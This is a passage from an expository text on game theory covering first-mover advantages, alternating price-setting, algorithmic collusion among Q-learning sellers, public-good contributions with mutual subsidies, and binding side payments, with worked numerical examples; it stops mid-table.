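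In both rows of the table, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that this holds whenever a symmetric game has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium and the payoff to a best-responding player changes in only one direction as the opponent's action increases. In the price duopoly, the follower earns more than the leader because its rival charges 4.29, while the leader's rival charges only 4.07. The follower is also best responding to its rival's price, and the leader is not. Even if the leader switched to its best response to 4.07, it would earn only 32.3, which is still less than the follower earns.

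Leading can also be worse than simultaneous play if the leader has to commit to a single action. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, a player who visibly commits to heads loses every time, whereas simultaneous play gives each player an expected payoff of 0. Committing to a fair coin toss only brings the leader's expected payoff back to 0. If the simultaneous game has a pure Nash equilibrium in which the follower's best response is unique, as in both duopolies, the leader can do at least as well as in that equilibrium by committing to its own part of it.

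### Who gets to lead

In the quality game, the seller does better by leading and the customer does no worse, so they have no reason to disagree about who moves first. If the customer leads, the seller will provide bad service whatever the customer has committed to, so the customer stays away, as in simultaneous play.

Two identical firms have more to disagree about. Von Stengel (2003), in an earlier version of the paper on follower payoffs, points out that either both want to lead or both want to follow. In 1990, the economists Hamilton and Slutsky analysed what happens when players choose the timing themselves. In one version of their game, each firm makes a binding announcement that it will act early or late, and the firms then act in that order. If both choose the same time, they play simultaneously. With quantities, the profits are:

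| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| Late | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Acting early is better whatever the other firm does, so both act early and neither leads. When the firms set prices instead, a firm does better to act late if its rival acts early, earning 33.2 rather than 32. If its rival acts late, it does better to act early and earn 32.1. So there are two equilibria in which one firm leads, and each firm prefers the one where its rival does. In a third equilibrium, each firm acts early with probability 0.11, and they act at the same time about four times out of five.

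In Hamilton and Slutsky's other version, a firm can lead only by committing to a quantity in the first period, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits sees any commitment its rival has made before choosing its own quantity. There are three pure equilibria. In two of them, one firm commits to 6 and the other waits and produces 3. In the third, both commit to 4, although waiting is never worse than committing to 4 and is sometimes better. Each firm would like to be the one that commits to 6, but if both do, total output is 12, and the price and both profits fall to zero.

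Suppose a firm expects its rival either to commit to a quantity of 6 or to wait. Committing to 6 itself earns the firm 2 more than waiting if the rival waits, but 9 less if the rival commits, so it should commit only if the chance that the rival commits is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the second firm has a cost of 1 per unit, the best quantities to lead with become 6.5 for the first firm and 5 for the second. The first firm should then commit if it thinks the chance that its rival commits is below 21 per cent, and the second if it thinks that chance is below 16 per cent. This gives some reason to expect the firm with lower costs to lead.

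Experiments with people have not matched the theory well. In the version with announcements, theory predicts that both firms will produce in the first period, but *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* reports that a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second. In the version with committed quantities, subjects rarely reached an outcome with a Stackelberg leader. They often produced the simultaneous-move quantities and sometimes restricted output together, partly because followers learned to reward restraint and punish exploitation. A follower can punish a leader with little loss to itself. In the duopoly above, a follower that answers an output of 6 with 4 instead of 3 lowers its own profit from 9 to 8 and the leader's from 18 to 12.

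Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, explain the behaviour by limited reasoning. In a cognitive hierarchy, the least sophisticated players choose at random, and everyone else best responds to a mixture of players who reason less deeply than they do. For realistic average depths of reasoning, the model rules out the Stackelberg equilibria. It predicts that firms either choose the simultaneous quantities, sometimes after a delay, or commit to a quantity between the simultaneous one and a Stackelberg leader's. In the duopoly above, a firm making such a commitment would choose a quantity between 4 and 6, and would lose less profit than by committing to 6 if its rival had also committed.

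### Taking turns at setting prices

When firms repeatedly take turns setting prices, each acts as a follower by responding to its rival's current price and as a leader by setting the price its rival will face next. Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), study two firms that sell identical goods. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and the two split it if their prices are equal. If they chose prices simultaneously, each would want to undercut the other until the price was at or near cost. With alternating moves, a firm's price stays in place for two periods, so its rival can respond while that price is still in effect.

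Maskin and Tirole look for Markov perfect equilibria. These are subgame-perfect equilibria in which players' strategies depend only on the facts that affect their present and future payoffs, and not on how play reached that point. Here the only such fact is the rival's current price. Let $V(r)$ be the discounted profit of a firm about to move when its rival charges $r$, and $W(p)$ that of a firm charging $p$ when its rival is about to move. If profit one period later is worth $\delta$ times as much as profit now, then

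$$V(r) = \max_p \,[\pi(p,r) + \delta W(p)], \qquad W(p) = \mathbb{E}\,[\pi(p,r') + \delta V(r')],$$

where $r'$ is the rival's reply to $p$, possibly random. These equations must hold for both firms at every price, including prices that the firms never charge in equilibrium.

In Maskin and Tirole's example, demand is 1 − p, there are no costs and the firms can charge any multiple of one sixth from 0 to 1. In convenient units, a firm with the market to itself earns 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 or 0 at these seven prices, so the monopoly price is 3/6. If the firms are patient enough, both of these patterns of replies are Markov perfect equilibria:

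| Rival's price | Reply with a stable price | Reply with a price cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| 5/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 3/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 or 3/6, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 3/6 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

With the stable replies, both firms end up charging 3/6 and earning 4.5 per period. Maskin and Tirole call this a focal price. A firm that raises its price loses all its customers, because its rival doesn't follow. A firm that cuts to 2/6 earns 8 immediately, but the rival then cuts to 1/6 and the first firm earns nothing. It can then do no better than return to 3/6, which means another period without sales. Over the three periods it earns 8, when it could have earned 13.5 by staying at 3/6.

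With the other replies, the firms undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Neither would gain by holding its price steady on the way down, since its rival would cut anyway. At zero, one of them eventually jumps to 5/6. Each would prefer the other to go first, because the firm that raises its price has no sales for a period and then faces a rival that undercuts it. Each firm therefore randomises between staying at zero and jumping, and if both are very patient, each stays with a probability of about 0.3 on its turn. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described it in the 1920s.

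Maskin and Tirole prove that when firms are patient and price steps are small, a focal price must yield at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit. In any symmetric equilibrium, including those with price cycles, each firm earns at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit on average. If firms moved simultaneously, they would earn almost nothing in a Markov perfect equilibrium. The higher profit from alternating also gives firms a reason to take turns. If they start by moving simultaneously and either can sit out a period, they will end up alternating.

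In Maskin and Tirole's companion model, where firms choose quantities and actions are strategic substitutes, more patience makes firms compete harder, because each produces more now to reduce its rival's later output. When firms choose prices, patience can have the opposite effect by making it worthwhile for a firm to raise its price first and wait for its rival to follow. A long commitment helps an established firm that has committed to a quantity, but it prevents a firm that has committed to a price from winning back customers after its rival undercuts it.

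Price cycles can occur even when firms sell differentiated goods. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, computed equilibria for markets with differentiated goods, limited capacity or three firms and found cycles in many of them. Price patterns in retail petrol markets that looked like Edgeworth cycles prompted the work.

### Coordinating by moving at different times

Alternation can also help players whose interests coincide. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. If they choose simultaneously in every round, they may stay at B forever, because neither gains by switching alone. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) prove that players who take turns and are patient enough cannot stay at B forever in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

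The proof begins with both players at A. Let v be the lowest average payoff they can expect, in a given equilibrium, from any point where both are at A. The player whose turn it is can stay at A, which pays 2 now and leaves both players at A for the next move. So v is at least 2(1 − δ) + δv, and therefore at least 2. Since 2 is the highest payoff in the game, the players never leave A. The argument requires that the other player cannot move at the same time.

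A player whose partner is already at A will therefore switch to A too. If both are at B, the player whose turn it is can switch to A, accept 0 for one period and rely on the other to follow. This gives an average payoff of 2δ, compared with 1 for staying at B forever, so in this game switching is better as long as δ exceeds one half. Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to random revision times, as long as no two players can revise at once.

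The result also requires that all players have the same payoffs, apart from differences of scale. When payoffs differ in other ways, Dutta's 1995 theorem generally applies instead. As Lagunoff and Matsui explain, patient players can then sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, get a sharper prediction by considering only Markov perfect equilibria. Suppose a player who is alone at B gets x instead of 0, with x below 2, so that both players still do best at A. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, A gives 1 on average and B gives (1 + x)/2, so A is the better choice, or "risk-dominant", if x is below 1. Ambrus and Ishii prove that if patient players revise their actions at random times, play is certain to settle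 at A in every Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when A is risk-dominant. If players are less patient, the efficient outcome can be the only possible one even when it is not risk-dominant. If the players disagree about which outcome is best, moving at different times can single out one outcome only at intermediate levels of patience.

### Sellers that learn to price in turn

Maskin and Tirole's firms know the demand for their goods and understand each other's strategies. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) asked whether simple learning algorithms could learn to behave similarly without that knowledge. The experiment, published in its final form in 2021, used Q-learning, an early form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Each seller keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price it could set in response to each price its rival may charge.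 It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one.

Suppose the seller charges p while its rival charges s, and the rival then changes its price to s′. In Klein's main experiment, the seller moved its estimate for p 30 per cent of the way towards

$$\pi(p,s) + \delta\,\pi(p,s') + \delta^2 \max_{p'} Q(p',s').$$

The first two terms are the profits during the two periods in which p is in force, and the third is the estimated profit from the next move onwards. Q-learning would converge to a best response under mild conditions if the rival's strategy were fixed, but this convergence is not guaranteed when both sellers are learning.

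Klein used Maskin and Tirole's market with seven prices, set δ at 0.95 and simulated 1,000 pairs of sellers for up to 500,000 periods. The sellers started by choosing every price at random and had almost stopped doing so by the end. Klein's competitive benchmark was a price cycle that earns each firm about 2.2 per period, in the units of the earlier example. The sellers' average profit fell between this and the 4.5 that each would earn at the monopoly price. Of the 1,000 runs, 667 ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the benchmark, and 241 of these were at the monopoly price.

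Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs to test whether sellers had learned to deter undercutting, since high prices alone do not show this. The price spiralled downwards, then jumped back to the monopoly level after several periods. The seller that made the cut earned more for one period but less overall, much as in Maskin and Tirole's stable equilibrium.

With 25 possible prices instead of seven, almost no runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. The sellers typically fell into price cycles in which the same seller always raised its price first and the other profited by undercutting it. In Maskin and Tirole's model, firms share the burden of raising prices first by randomising, which Q-learning cannot learn to do. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but usually only one seller earned about the monopoly profit or more.

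Calvano and colleagues had found collusive strategies among Q-learning sellers that set prices simultaneously, but those sellers needed to remember earlier prices. In Klein's market, a seller only has to see its rival's current price. Klein notes that collusion there would be prevented if both sellers updated simultaneously and had no memory of past prices. Sellers may also have reason to update at different speeds. Klein describes a model by Brown and MacKay in which firms choose different speeds and become leader and follower, prices rise, and both firms gain.

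*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) studies how prices change when Q-learning sellers can see shifts in demand. In Maskin and Tirole's earlier model of fully rational firms, a modest rise in demand can start a temporary price war, because a firm gains by cutting its price to win a larger market share before prices go up.

*Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm's objective. In Klein's 500,000-period runs, for example, sellers were still choosing half their prices at random after 25,000 periods, yet with δ at 0.95, profit 100 periods away is worth less than 1 per cent of the same profit today. *Artificial Collusion* also objects that such experiments commit both competitors to the same algorithm. A firm that expected its rival to use Q-learning might do better with a different algorithm.

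Klein presents the experiment as a proof of concept and doubts that real sellers rely on Q-learning alone. Klein suggests training the algorithm in a simulated market before using it in a real one. That would remove most of the costly experimentation, but the seller would still have to guess how its rival's algorithm behaves. Klein also cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who inferred from pricing patterns which stations had adopted algorithms. Where two competing stations had both adopted them, margins rose by 28 per cent on average. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with learning, but the researchers could not see which algorithms the stations were using.

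## Contributing in turn and subsidising others

In the quantity duopoly, the leader produces more than it would in simultaneous play, because this makes its rival produce less. When two agents pay for something they both use, the leader contributes less than in simultaneous play, because this makes the other contribute more.

### Paying for a shared good

Suppose two towns build flood defences on the same river, and every unit that either town builds protects both. Economists call this a public good. Each unit costs 1. If the larger town builds g₁ units and the smaller town g₂, the supply is G = g₁ + g₂ and the towns' payoffs are

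$$u_1(G) - g_1 \quad \text{and} \quad u_2(G) - g_2.$$

Suppose the defences are worth 10 ln G to the larger town and 8 ln G to the smaller one, where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit is then worth 10/G to the larger town and 8/G to the smaller. The American economist Hal Varian published a version of this model with general value functions in 1994.

If the larger town builds nothing, the smaller town builds until an extra unit is worth no more than its cost, which happens at 8 units. This is its standalone contribution, ĝ₂. If the larger town has already built 3 units, the smaller town adds 5 to bring the total to 8. If the larger town has built 8 or more, the smaller town adds nothing. The follower's best response is therefore

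$$g_2 = \max\{\hat g_2 - g_1,\; 0\}.$$

It falls by one unit for every unit the leader builds until it reaches zero, and then stays there.

The larger town has a standalone contribution of 10. In simultaneous play it always wants to bring the total up to 10, while the smaller town would stop at 8. The only Nash equilibrium is for the larger town to build all 10 units and the smaller town none, with payoffs of 13.0 and 18.4.

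If the larger town builds first, each of its first 8 units only replaces one that the smaller town would have built, so these units cost it money and add nothing to the supply. Units beyond the eighth do add to the supply, and its best choice in that range is to build 10, for a payoff of 13.0. It does better to build nothing, because the smaller town then builds 8, and the payoffs are 20.8 for the larger town and 8.6 for the smaller. The larger town can't free ride like this in simultaneous play, because if the smaller town were building 8 units, the larger town would want to add 2 more. Moving first helps the larger town because it can't add those units after the smaller town has built.

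If the smaller town moves first, it builds nothing and the outcome is the same as in simultaneous play, so taking turns either leaves the supply at 10 or reduces it to 8. Varian proves that two agents who contribute in turn never supply more than they would by contributing simultaneously, if each would spend more on both the public good and its private consumption when richer. The order stops mattering when the agents' values are far enough apart. If the smaller town valued the defences at less than about 3.7 ln G, the larger town would build all 10 units even if it moved first, because free riding would give it too little protection.

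Suppose the towns bid for the right to build first. The larger town would pay up to 7.8, because it gets 20.8 by leading and 13.0 by following. The smaller town would pay up to 9.8, because it gets 18.4 by leading and 8.6 by following. The smaller town, which values the defences less, therefore wins, and the supply stays at 10. It bids more because building first lets a town free ride on the other, and the larger town would build more. The bids differ by 2.0, which is also how much higher the towns' combined payoff is with 10 units than with 8.

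A leader that doesn't know the follower's value may contribute something as insurance against a less willing follower. If the smaller town's standalone contribution is equally likely to be 8 or 1, the larger town does best to build 5 units. This is half of what it would build alone, because each unit between 1 and 8 adds to the supply only if the smaller town's standalone contribution is 1. The total supply is 5 in that case and 8 otherwise.

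### What people did in the experiment

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested the model on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played in pairs for 15 rounds, and in each round every student had 17 tokens to keep or contribute. Each token kept earned that student 50 points, while each token contributed earned points for both members of the pair, with smaller returns as the pair's total contribution grew. One member had a standalone contribution of 15 tokens and the other 6. Students kept their roles but changed partners at random, and the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round.

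The table gives averages over all rounds, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

| Order of play | Total contributed | Points, high-value player | Points, low-value player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 14.3 (15) | 1289 (1150) | 1311 (1555) |
| Low-value player first | 13.3 (15) | 1293 (1150) | 1269 (1555) |
| High-value player first | 10.2 (6) | 1203 (1340) | 1228 (890) |

Contributions were lowest when the high-value player moved first, as the theory predicts. The difference from each of the other orders had a p-value of 0.029, the smallest possible when comparing four independent groups with four others. But Gächter and colleagues report that high-value leaders contributed 7.7 tokens on average instead of the predicted zero, and that their followers contributed 2.5 instead of the predicted 6.

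High-value players also earned less by leading than by following, although theory predicts that leading would earn them 190 points more. Low-value players earned about the same in either role over the whole experiment, but in the last five rounds they earned more by leading (1289 points against 1172), so a first-mover advantage may have been emerging for them.

The main reason is that many followers refused to make up for a leader's low contribution. When the low-value player led, followers contributed less than their best response in 49 per cent of games, rising to 63 per cent in the last five rounds. Across both orders of play, 65 per cent of such shortfalls came after the leader had contributed at most 2 tokens. Gächter and colleagues interpret them as punishment. Some of this pattern could come from mistakes, because followers have the most room to fall short after a low contribution.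 But mistakes should become rarer with practice, and the shortfalls became more common.

The follower loses little by punishing the leader here, as in the quantity duopoly. Under the formula behind the experiment's payoffs, a high-value follower who responds to a contribution of zero with 10 tokens instead of 15 loses about 34 points and reduces the leader's payoff by about 191.

In a second set of treatments, Gächter and colleagues lowered the low-value player's standalone contribution to 2. The high-value player should then contribute 15, whatever the order of moves. Total contributions were close to 15 in all three orders, averaging 14.3, but both types of player earned more by following than by leading. High-value players earned 1321 points as followers and 1164 as leaders, while low-value players earned 1373 and 1219.

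The theory predicted individual contributions best when the high-value player led. In that case, leaders contributed 13.1 tokens and followers 1.0. A low-value follower could have made the outcome more equal only by rewarding the leader with a contribution above its own best response, and few did so. When the low-value player led, the high-value follower could punish free riding by contributing less. Followers were more willing to punish than to reward, so players who moved first risked punishment and gained little from being generous.

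An earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, with players whose values were closer together, found that the difference in total contributions between the two orders had disappeared by the end. Field evidence on charities sometimes shows the opposite effect, with early gifts increasing later ones. Gächter and colleagues cite a study by List and Lucking-Reiley in which raising a campaign's initial funding from 10 to 67 per cent of its goal increased later donations nearly sixfold. One possible explanation is that early gifts signal to later donors that a charity is worth supporting. They can't have this effect in Varian's model, where everyone already knows what the good is worth.

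### Subsidising each other

The larger town can do even better by paying part of the smaller town's building costs than by moving first. If it pays a share s of them, the smaller town's own cost per unit falls to 1 − s and its standalone contribution rises to 8/(1 − s). With a subsidy just above 20 per cent, the smaller town will build slightly more than 10 units by itself, so the larger town has no reason to build any. The larger town then pays about 2 in subsidies instead of 10 in building costs, and its payoff rises from 13.0 to 21.0. The smaller town's payoff falls from 18.4 to 10.4.

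The smaller town now pays for most of the defences, and it can shift the building back to the larger town by subsidising it. At the start it had no reason to do this, since the larger town was already building everything without a subsidy. In general, an agent that is contributing benefits from offering the other agent a small subsidy that makes it take over.

Varian adds a stage in which both agents name their subsidy rates at the same time, before they contribute. The smaller town pays a share s₁ of the larger town's costs, and the larger town pays a share s₂ of the smaller town's. For another unit, the larger town then pays 1 − s₁ if it builds the unit itself, or s₂ if it has the smaller town build it.

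If the two rates add up to less than one, each town prefers to have the other build, because s₂ < 1 − s₁ for the larger town and s₁ < 1 − s₂ for the smaller. The town that is building can then gain by slightly raising the subsidy it offers, which makes the other take over. If the rates add up to more than one, building is cheaper for each town than subsidising, so a town that is paying subsidies gains by cutting its rate slightly and building instead. In equilibrium, therefore, s₁ + s₂ = 1.

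Each town must also be just willing to build at its own subsidised cost. If one of them were further from building, the other could raise its subsidy to that point without having to pay anything. So

$$u_1'(G) = 1 - s_1, \qquad u_2'(G) = 1 - s_2, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad u_1'(G) + u_2'(G) = 2 - (s_1 + s_2) = 1.$$

The left side of the last equation is what another unit is worth to both towns together, and the right side is what it costs. The supply that satisfies the equation maximises their combined payoff. In the example, 10/G + 8/G = 1, so the towns supply 18 units. The smaller town pays 44 per cent of the larger town's costs, and the larger town pays 56 per cent of the smaller town's.

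The equilibrium doesn't determine who builds. If the larger town builds all 18 units, it gets 8 back from the smaller town. If the smaller town builds them, it gets 10 back from the larger. Either way, the larger town ends up paying 10 and the smaller town 8.

This is the Lindahl allocation, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Each user of a public good pays a personal price per unit. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices every user wants the same quantity. Here the prices are 10/18 for the larger town and 8/18 for the smaller, and both want 18 units. An outsider setting these prices would have to find out what the good is worth to each user, but in the subsidy game the towns set each other's prices.

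| Arrangement | Supply | Larger town | Smaller town | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, or smaller town first | 10 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 31.4 |
| Larger town first | 8 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 29.4 |
| Mutual subsidies | 18 | 18.9 | 15.1 | 34.0 |

Mutual subsidies give the highest combined payoff, but the smaller town, which had been free riding, receives 3.3 less than under simultaneous play. It can't avoid this by refusing to offer a subsidy, because the larger town would then choose a rate just above 20 per cent and leave it with a payoff of 10.4.

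Donors often match each other's gifts instead of paying subsidies, and the same reasoning applies. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Guttman. In the towns' case, the larger town would add 1.25 units for every unit the smaller town builds, and the smaller town would add 0.8 for every unit the larger town builds. These two rates multiply to one, as do the equilibrium matching rates in Boadway and colleagues' model. This is the counterpart of subsidy rates adding up to one.

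### What the efficient result assumes

Varian's result requires each agent to know how much the other values the good, since an agent chooses its subsidy by working out how the other will respond.

The subsidies must also be binding. If the smaller town builds 18 units and the larger town then refuses to pay its share, the smaller town's payoff is only 5.1, less than it gets by building 8 units without help. Boadway and colleagues are interested in agreements between countries, where no government can enforce a promise, and they cite unfulfilled aid pledges as evidence that commitment can't be assumed.

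The derivation above also relies on quasilinear utility, meaning that each agent's payoff is its value for the public good plus the money it has left. A payment then doesn't change what another unit of the good is worth to an agent in money. Varian describes related schemes that reach Lindahl allocations with more general preferences and more agents. With three agents, each would like someone else to do the subsidising. In one of the schemes, the first agent therefore sets the rate at which the second subsidises the third, the second sets the rate at which the third subsidises the first, and so on, so that no agent chooses a price it has to pay.

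Boadway and colleagues also consider the case where only one country can commit. The outcome can still be efficient, but it isn't the Lindahl allocation. For example, the larger town could commit to building 3.5 units if the smaller town builds 14.5, and none otherwise. The smaller town gets 8.6 whether it accepts or builds 8 units alone, so it is just willing to accept. The supply is 18, and the larger town gets 25.4. This commitment combines a threat with a promise, and the larger town captures the entire gain over the outcome in which it leads and builds nothing.

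### When both sides can promise anything

Giving both players unrestricted power to commit may produce a conflict if either could take most of the gain by committing alone. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study players who can make binding promises of payment before a game, where the payments can depend in any way on what the players then do. The outcome can be inefficient even though everyone knows the payoffs and making promises costs nothing.

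In their main example, each of two players can contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Contribute | Don't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Don't contribute | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without payments, neither contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by holding back, so both contribute and each gets 2. These promises work like Varian's subsidies.

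But the row player can gain by making a different promise. Suppose the column player still offers 2 for the row player's contribution, while the row player promises to pay the column player 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes. The net payoffs become:

| | Contribute | Don't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Don't contribute | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The row player now does better by not contributing, whatever the column player does. Knowing this, the column player contributes, because it then gets 0.1 instead of 0. The row player gets 2.9, more than the 2 it would get if both contributed. The payment it promises for the column player's unit is a subsidy, and the payment it promises for its own unit is a fine on itself that commits it to not contributing. The fine works like the incumbent's contract in the entry game, which made sharing the market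 unattractive to the incumbent itself.

Jackson and Wilkie generalise this using a player's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. They prove that in a two-player game where players don't randomise over which promises to make, promises can lead to an outcome in equilibrium only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. This is because a player can cancel any promise from the other by promising to pay the same amount back in the same circumstances, and can then add the promises it would have made alone. In the example, each player's solo payoff is 3 but the highest combined payoff is 4, so the efficient outcome can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibria have players randomising over their promises, and they are inefficient.

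The same test rules out an efficient outcome for the two towns if they can promise anything. The larger town could secure 25.4 by committing to build nothing and paying the smaller town 3.5 to build 18 units. The smaller town could secure 21.0 by committing to build nothing and paying the larger town 2.1 to build 18 units. These payoffs add up to 46.4, but the towns can get at most 34.0 between them.

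In the quantity duopoly, too, either firm could secure at least 28.8 by paying its rival to stay out of the market, and twice that exceeds the monopoly profit of 36. The firms therefore can't use these promises to share the monopoly profit, which is good for their customers. Small changes in payoffs can reverse the result. Suppose that in the contribution game each player gets 3 if both contribute and 1 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 0 and the other player gets 4. Without payments, each player still always does better by not contributing. But each player's solo payoff is 3, so promises can support the outcome in which both contribute.

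Jackson and Wilkie explain that their result doesn't contradict Varian's because Varian allows only payments in proportion to what the other agent contributes. The row player's profitable promise also depends on its own contribution, so Varian's rules exclude it. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) likewise distinguishes the limited payments in earlier papers from the arbitrary ones Jackson and Wilkie allow. Jackson and Wilkie argue that a promise that depends on both agents' contributions is just as simple, and that donors do offer to match all contributions, including their own. Varian's result therefore requires something that prevents players from making such promises. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that this need may help explain why institutions restrict the contracts people can make.

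With three or more players, unrestricted promises cause less trouble. Suppose one player promises to pay a large sum M to each of two others if it takes a certain action. This commitment is hard to undo, because one of the others could cancel it only by promising 2M back, while receiving only M itself. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game then survives, and that the players can also support any combination of actions that leaves everyone at least as well off as in some Nash equilibrium. Two players can get the same benefit by bringing in a third party with no stake in the game to hold deposits. Efficient outcomes are then possible but not guaranteed, because inefficient equilibria survive too. The results also assume that players don't form coalitions to cancel someone's promise together.

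Changing how two players make their promises may also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that taking turns to make offers supports more efficient outcomes of a certain kind than making them simultaneously. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) let players pledge transfers only in small, capped steps over several rounds, and each further round requires everyone's consent. They prove that, for almost any game with a Nash equilibrium, this procedure can reach every division of the maximum combined payoff that leaves all players better off than in that equilibrium. In the towns' case, it could reach a supply of 18 with a payoff above 18.4 for the smaller town and above 13.0 for the larger. The Lindahl allocation is not among these outcomes, because it leaves the smaller town worse off than simultaneous play does.

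### A leader who can also pay

The conflict doesn't arise if only one player can commit. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and, at the same time, to payments that depend on the outcome. A company does something similar when it sets its working rules and bonuses before employees respond. In the following game, the leader picks the row and needs both kinds of commitment.

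| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Down | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |

The leader can get more than zero only if Up and Left occur together. Committing to a strategy isn't enough, because the follower prefers Right to Left unless the leader always plays Down, which gives the leader −1. Promising payments isn't enough either. If the leader always plays Up, it has to pay 2 to make Left as good as Middle for the follower, which uses up its whole gain. It would have to play Down sometimes to make Middle less attractive, but it wouldn't do so without a commitment.

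The leader can get a payoff of one third by combining a mixed commitment with a promised payment. It commits to Up with probability two thirds and Down with probability one third, and promises to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Up and Left. Every reply is then worth two thirds to the follower, who breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing Left. The risk of Down makes Middle less attractive, and the payment makes Left as good as Right.

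With one follower whose payoffs are known, the leader can find its best commitment efficiently. If it has to choose a single action, it can go through every outcome and calculate the smallest payment that would make the follower choose its part of that outcome. If it can mix, it solves one linear program for each follower action $j$, as it would without payments, but with an extra variable $t$ for the expected payment:

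$$\max_{x,\,t} \; \sum_i x_i\, u_L(i,j) - t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,j) + t \ge \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,k) \;\text{ for every } k, \quad t \ge 0.$$

The probabilities $x_i$ are again non-negative and add up to one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld classify other cases as "easy" if a polynomial-time algorithm exists and "hard" if the problem is NP-hard.

| Setting | Leader commits to one action | Leader commits to a mixture |
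|---|---|---|
| One follower, known payoffs | Easy | Easy |
| Two followers who respond simultaneously | Hard | Hard |
| Three players who commit in turn | Easy | Hard |
| Any number of followers, private recommendations | Easy | Easy |
| One follower with uncertain payoffs | Hard | Hard |
| One follower, leader's own payoffs uncertain | Hard | Easy |

With two followers who respond simultaneously, the problem is hard even if the leader has only one action, because finding the followers' equilibrium that is best for the leader is hard. Private recommendations remove this difficulty, as they do in Conitzer and Korzhyk's model without payments.

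When three players commit in turn to single actions, the leader can promise that, if the second player departs from the leader's plan, it will pay the third player a very large sum to choose whatever hurts the second player most. The second player then follows the plan, so the leader never has to pay.

Being able to pay makes the leader's problem harder when there is one follower whose payoffs are uncertain. Without payments, a leader choosing a single action can work out how each type of follower would respond to each action. A leader that can also pay faces the same problem as a shop that has to price many items for a customer who will buy only one and whose tastes it knows only as probabilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that computing the best payments is at least as hard as finding the most profitable prices. The hardness result for this case depends on a standard assumption in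 complexity theory.

In the quality game, being able to pay the customer does not help a seller that can commit to a level of service. Suppose the seller provides good service with probability p and also pays the customer t for buying. The customer is willing to buy if 2p + t ≥ 1, and the seller then earns 3 − p − t. Raising p by 0.01 makes buying worth 0.02 more to the customer and reduces the seller's earnings by 0.01, whereas a payment with the same effect on the customer reduces them by 0.02. The seller's best commitment is therefore still p = 0.5 with no payment, which earns it 2.5. If it could promise payments but not commit to a level of service, it could earn at most 2, for example by providing bad service and paying the customer 1 to buy.

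If good service is expensive enough to provide, the seller earns more by paying the buyer to accept bad service than by mixing good and bad service. For example, if the seller earned only 0.5 from providing good service to a buyer, instead of 2, an even mixture would earn it 1.75, while bad service with a payment of 1 would still earn it 2.

Payments can also induce replies that no choice of strategy could. For example, a small discount for cash is enough to get a customer who doesn't care how they pay to use cash.

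## Payments to and between learning agents

In the models of Varian and of Jackson and Wilkie, each player works out in advance how a promised payment will change the other's choice. A learning agent doesn't have to, because it counts payments as part of its payoff and, over many rounds, moves towards the actions that have given it the highest payoffs. People who use such agents can therefore pay to influence each other's agents, and so can outsiders.

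### Users who let their agents pay each other

*Paying to Do Better* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies a game with two phases. First, each user chooses a payment policy, which sets how much its agent will pay each other agent after a round, depending on what all the agents did in that round. Payments can't exceed some large limit M. The agents, all no-regret learners, then play the underlying game repeatedly, and their payoffs include the payments they make and receive. The users care only about their long-run average payoff. Online advertising works somewhat like this, since software may bid in thousands of auctions an hour on an advertiser's behalf.

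Kolumbus and colleagues begin with a lopsided prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
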